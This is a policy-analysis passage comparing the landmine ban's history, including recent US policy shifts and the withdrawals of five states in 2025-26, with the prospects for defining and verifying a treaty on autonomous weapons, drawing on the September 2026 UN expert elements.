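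In June 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would no longer produce or acquire antipersonnel mines and was looking for ways to join the treaty eventually. Just Security notes that the announcement came on the last day of the treaty's review conference in Mozambique. That September the administration also gave up using the mines anywhere except on the Korean peninsula. The United States had refused to sign the treaty, but it must have cared to some extent what the members thought, because it timed its concessions to their meetings.

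The policy has changed repeatedly since then. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* describes how the first Trump administration in 2020 again let commanders use mines anywhere, provided the mines could destroy or deactivate themselves. The Biden administration went back to the Korea-only rule in 2022. In November and December 2024, it announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the administration called this a "limited exception".

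On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the 2022 policy. In a memo published by the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, he ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days. According to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, he wanted the new policy to lift the geographic limits and described mines as a "force multiplier". The recommendation was due in early March 2026, and it is unclear whether a new policy has followed.

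Most of these limits were executive policy, which the next administration could cancel. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021) wants Congress to enact a ban that applies worldwide, including in Korea. American planners most expected to need mines in Korea, and no administration gave them up there. Biden restored the restrictions but then made an exception when Ukraine was losing ground. Stigma seems to have deterred the United States from using mines mainly where it could manage without them.

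### The members who left

Members of the treaty have behaved similarly. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the five left between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. They were the first states to leave the treaty. All five border Russia and cited the security situation in their region. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland now plan to manufacture millions of antipersonnel mines. Lebanon has joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members.

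Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw during a war. Instead, its government notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, because the treaty does not allow suspension. They could not enforce their decision, and the 2026 Monitor found that Ukraine had been using mines.

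All this supports the less flattering view that the treaty succeeded because many states gave up mines they no longer needed. After the Cold War, most European armies stopped preparing to defend their own borders against an invasion. Campaigners themselves argued that mines had little military use, and a 1996 Red Cross study, endorsed by military officers from many countries, made the same case. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did not join until 2012 and was among the first to withdraw when the danger of invasion returned.

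But need does not explain everything. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and chaired one of its working groups in 2025. Lebanon joined soon after a war with Israel. The treaty also made it harder for the five to change their minds. States had adopted the ban partly because they gave up little by doing so. But the five then destroyed their stocks, so a government that wanted mines again had to find a manufacturer and pay for new ones.

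Campaigners respond to the withdrawals by pointing to the harm mines do after a war. Mark Hiznay, the Monitor's editor for ban policy, said in a press release from Landmine Monitor (2025) that if the five states use mines, clearing the land and helping the victims could take decades. Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* adds that many victims are people who returned home believing the danger was over. These are strong reasons for Poland and Finland not to lay mines on their own soil, but both governments knew them when they left the treaty and decided that the threat from Russia mattered more.

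### What could carry over to autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons could probably have some of the same effects as the landmine treaty. Members that felt safe would stop buying and exporting the forbidden weapons, and the market would shrink. A large membership might also embarrass a future American administration into adopting its own limits on the weapons, at least for wars in which it did not badly need them. These would be real gains, though smaller than the advocates hope.

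States would probably withdraw from an autonomous weapons treaty too, perhaps with worse effects. Estonia and Poland would still border Russia and have the same reasons to leave. A state that leaves the mine treaty has to make or buy millions of mines before it can use them. With drones, that delay could largely disappear, since a software change might be enough to make them autonomous.

The landmine campaign also drew much of its moral force from people injured long after a war had ended, an advantage its successor lacks. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that at least 65 states and other areas have, or may have, land contaminated by antipersonnel mines. Governments of such countries had their own reasons to want the weapon gone, whatever the major powers did. An autonomous drone usually explodes when it attacks. It may leave some dangerous debris, but most of its victims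 would die during the war, when other weapons were also killing many people, and a large share of the drone's victims would be soldiers. A massacre of the kind Russell fears might produce comparable revulsion, but only after it had happened.

It is also usually obvious when a mine has injured someone, but the wreckage of a drone does not show whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2021 a UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack, but other experts have pointed out that the report does not establish whether the drones chose targets on their own. A government accused of using a forbidden autonomous weapon could say that a human had been in control, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

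## Whether a ban on software can be defined and verified

The dispute over the Kargu drones in Libya could hardly have arisen over mines, because a mine is a physical object and anyone who opens a crate of them can see what it holds. Autonomy is a capability that a drone, boat or gun turret can have, and it depends mostly on software. Much of this software is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. With some changes, the program that a delivery drone uses to recognise and avoid cars could guide an armed drone into one.

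Scharre and Lamberth argue that limits on weapons work best when they are simple enough for both sides to understand in the same way. A rule of "no AI" would lack the clarity of "no gas" because people define AI in many ways and armies also use it for routine jobs, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. They compare it to a late nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology, which would have left unclear whether an army could move its troops by civilian railway.

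Campaigners want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons, not military AI as a whole. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states could define submarines and aircraft, although both relied on general-purpose engines. Limits on those weapons failed because of how they were used in war. States may likewise be able to define an autonomous weapon without defining AI. The difficult cases are borderline weapons, such as a drone whose pilot picks out a column of vehicles and whose software then decides which one to hit.

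### Exceptions in the fine print

The Mine Ban Treaty had difficult cases too, and its drafters dealt with them in the definitions. Members promise never to use antipersonnel mines, but a mine is antipersonnel only if it is designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The treaty therefore allows mines meant for vehicles, even if they have a device that sets them off when someone tampers with them, and charges that a soldier detonates by remote control.

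The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions has a more elaborate exception. It allows a weapon with fewer than ten bomblets if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronics to destroy or deactivate itself. The treaty thus exempts some bomblets partly because they can find their own targets.

Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters of both treaties understood that a ban stigmatises a weapon more if it looks complete, so they put the exceptions where few people would read them. This worked because the weapons already existed and the drafters knew what they were exempting. This approach is much harder with a technology that is still changing. In 1899, for example, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas but did not think of canisters, which Germany used in the First World War.

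Scharre and Lamberth recommend that rules for new weapons address a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, as the ban on lasers intended to blind people does. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to adopt a rule of this kind, banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Most of the wording comes from the mine treaty. The ban would apply whether the weapon found people with a pressure plate, a heat sensor or a neural network, so it should date less quickly than a list of exempt systems. The experts' draft of July 2026 had no such ban.

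### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the description of the weapons in the elements adopted on 4 September. The description covers any set of weapons and other technology that together are "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

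Sari thinks this wording is broader than it looks. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, so the combination that counts as the weapon can change from one attack to the next.

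A drone with an autonomous mode seems to count as "capable" even while a pilot is flying it. It is less clear whether a drone counts if it has the necessary camera and processor but would need new software. Many drones now in use could fall into this second group, and a treaty would have to settle whether it covers them.

The elements also require "control and human judgement". Until the last week, the phrase was "human judgement and control", and delegates spent hours on the difference. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that the old order suggested continuous human supervision, when people can also exercise judgement as they design a system, plan a mission or decide to activate a weapon. Singapore opposed a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout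 an operation, saying it seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Even the Red Cross said that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only over its effects in a particular attack.

An army could therefore probably comply without having a soldier approve each strike, provided that it limited what the weapon could attack, where and for how long. But the Red Cross noted that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or time. Russia would leave even more to individual states. According to the transcript of a September meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate said that states should decide for themselves which forms of control to use. If they do, outsiders cannot say that a state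 has too little control over its weapons.

The adopted text leaves out several earlier provisions that might have helped outsiders. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, had a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. According to the United Nations' transcript of that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development, and to the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

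The Mine Ban Treaty works largely through its rules on production and stockpiles, which members can follow and report on in peacetime. The September elements mostly concern how armies test and use their weapons, and use is harder for outsiders to observe.

### What an inspector would see

Suppose two armies own the same small uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. In one army, the software finds a target, shows it to a soldier and fires only if the soldier approves. In the other, it fires without approval. Both vehicles have the same gun, camera, processor and radio, so an inspector who walked around them could not tell them apart.

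The inspector could ask to read the code. Few armies would agree, because an enemy might learn from it how the vehicle recognises targets and how to fool it. If an army did agree, it could load a different program after the inspector had left. Scharre and Lamberth consider this the main weakness of inspections. An army could send new software to its whole fleet quickly, whereas a state that cheats on a missile treaty needs time and factories to build the missiles.

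*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. The two vehicles would be easier to inspect in one respect, because the step that waits for a soldier's approval can be ordinary code. An inspector could confirm that this code is there without understanding the neural network, although the army could remove it the next day.

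### Four possible remedies

Scharre and Lamberth discuss four ways around the problem. The most direct is to accept intrusive inspections and make them harder to cheat, for instance by monitoring the software continuously or building the restriction into the hardware. They also hope for methods that would verify what a program does without revealing the program itself.

Later research has made these ideas more concrete but not ready for the battlefield. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a cryptographic method that took 803 seconds to prove a single run of the language model Llama-13B on a data-centre chip. A drone's image-recognition model would be much smaller, but it has to process many images a second. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices for checking what AI chips do in data centres might be adapted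 for drones. If the devices verified compliance without enforcing it, though, a state could stop the verification at any moment and break its promise. According to the paper, the arrangement could still be stable if each side wanted it and could respond in kind. That requires rivals to be in the same agreement, which a coalition treaty does not offer.

Ordinary factory inspections are closer to being practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, though it predicts that political will and the loss of secrecy will be large obstacles. These inspectors would look for especially powerful new weapons. They could count drones on an assembly line, but they could not tell from the count which drones needed a pilot.

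States could instead limit physical features that others can observe. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules on size, weight, endurance or payload, which are hard to change quickly. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only the nuclear-armed ones, because it was hard to tell which were which. Such a rule would also ban weapons that nobody objected to. Giving up small armed drones may have looked like a modest sacrifice in 2022, but it would be a much larger one now that piloted drones have become one of the main weapons in the war in Ukraine.

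A third possibility is to regulate behaviour, as Scharre's proposed rules for autonomous ships would. Other navies could watch what a ship did, whatever algorithm it ran. This works well for peacetime encounters at sea, but not where behaviour is hidden, as in nuclear command, and a software update could change how the ship acts later. It also does little to settle the central dispute about drones, because a drone dives at a truck in the same way whether a person or software chose the target.

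The last remedy is to restrict computing hardware. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips it needed for 5G networks. Scharre and Lamberth warn that production may spread and that more efficient software may reduce the computing power an AI system needs. A more basic objection is that the restriction helps only if the forbidden weapon needs special chips, and a drone that recognises vehicles can run on far less computing power than a large language model. Much of the recent research on verification concerns data centres, which are large and consume a lot of electricity, so it would help more with a treaty on advanced AI than with one on small drones.

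### Treaties without inspectors

Treaty supporters can reply that the landmine ban has no formal inspection regime either. Its members report on the destruction of their stocks, and campaigners look for violations and rely on stigma to discourage them. Scharre and Lamberth list several other agreements without formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on gas warfare. In their view, states need to be able to see whether others comply, by whatever means.

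This is a good reply to the view that every treaty needs inspectors, but mines are much easier to observe than software. Deminers dig them up and can often get some idea of who made them from the type. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to rely on the same kind of outside observation, even though outsiders can't see the forbidden feature.

But a coalition treaty might need less verification than the skeptics suppose. Brazil has little reason to worry that Austria is secretly making its drones autonomous. Poland would worry about Russia, but if Russia had not joined, there would be no promise to verify. Verification is a much bigger problem for the agreements Scharre prefers, which would include the major powers, because each power would give up a weapon only if it believed the others had too.

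The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better precedent for such an agreement. It covers dual-use materials such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and also mustard gas. The convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, so a company may make the chemical for ink but not for gas, and inspectors visit industrial plants to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that states have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, most of which have been verifiably destroyed. This is strong evidence that a technology's civilian uses do not make a ban impossible.

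Chemical weapons inspectors have advantages that they would lack with drones, though. Chemical production needs tanks, pipes and raw materials in quantities that have to match a plant's declared output, whereas copying a program uses up no materials. Gas also leaves traces in soil and blood. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in 2020 investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine three years earlier. The convention did not prevent those attacks, but the evidence made them hard to deny. Members may also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has ever carried one out.

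### A million targets

Scharre concedes that one kind of autonomous weapon, a mass swarm of small drones, would be easier to detect, because people can review only so many targets. For example, if an attack had a million targets and each took ten seconds to review, one person working without sleep would need about 116 days. A thousand reviewers would need about 2.8 hours.

A large army could find a thousand reviewers, so a large number of targets is weak evidence that software chose them unless the attack is also fast. If all million strikes came within ten minutes, the army would have needed nearly 17,000 reviewers, and a claim that humans had chosen every target would be hard to believe. This assumes ten seconds per target. At one second each, a thousand reviewers could approve the million targets in about 17 minutes, though it is doubtful that a one-second look counts as human judgement.

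There are other innocent explanations. If the targets were buildings, officers could have approved a list of coordinates weeks before. Even in an attack with a thousand drones, ten reviewers spending ten seconds on each target could approve them all in 17 minutes. Outsiders would have to infer autonomy from whether people could practically have approved the targets. That inference might be enough to accuse a government after the sort of massacre that Russell fears, but not after most of the drone attacks in a war like Ukraine's.

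### Which rules would be easiest to check

Limits on size and payload are the easiest to verify, because an inspector can weigh a captured drone. In 2019, Russell and others considered a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Inspectors could weigh a light drone but would still have to show that it was autonomous, unless the limit also applied to piloted drones. A limit on how long a weapon may hunt for targets is also hard to verify by inspection if it exists only in software. States could make it easier to check by limiting battery or fuel capacity.

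Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft in peacetime are also fairly easy to check, at least after an incident, since the other side is usually watching. A ban on very large swarms is the next easiest to check. Factories that make millions of drones would be weak evidence of a violation, because Ukraine already makes millions, mostly for human pilots to fly remotely. Equipment for launching thousands at once would be stronger evidence.

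A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is harder to verify, although its wording is perhaps the clearest. Even if outsiders could show that a drone had killed a soldier on its own, they would not know whether its software had targeted him or the truck beside him.

The requirement of human judgement and control is the hardest to check, because it depends on what a commander knew about the weapon and the surroundings, and on whether the person who launched the attack had time to think. Good records of each attack would help, which is one reason to regret that the experts dropped traceability from the text, but the army accused of breaking the rule would keep those records.
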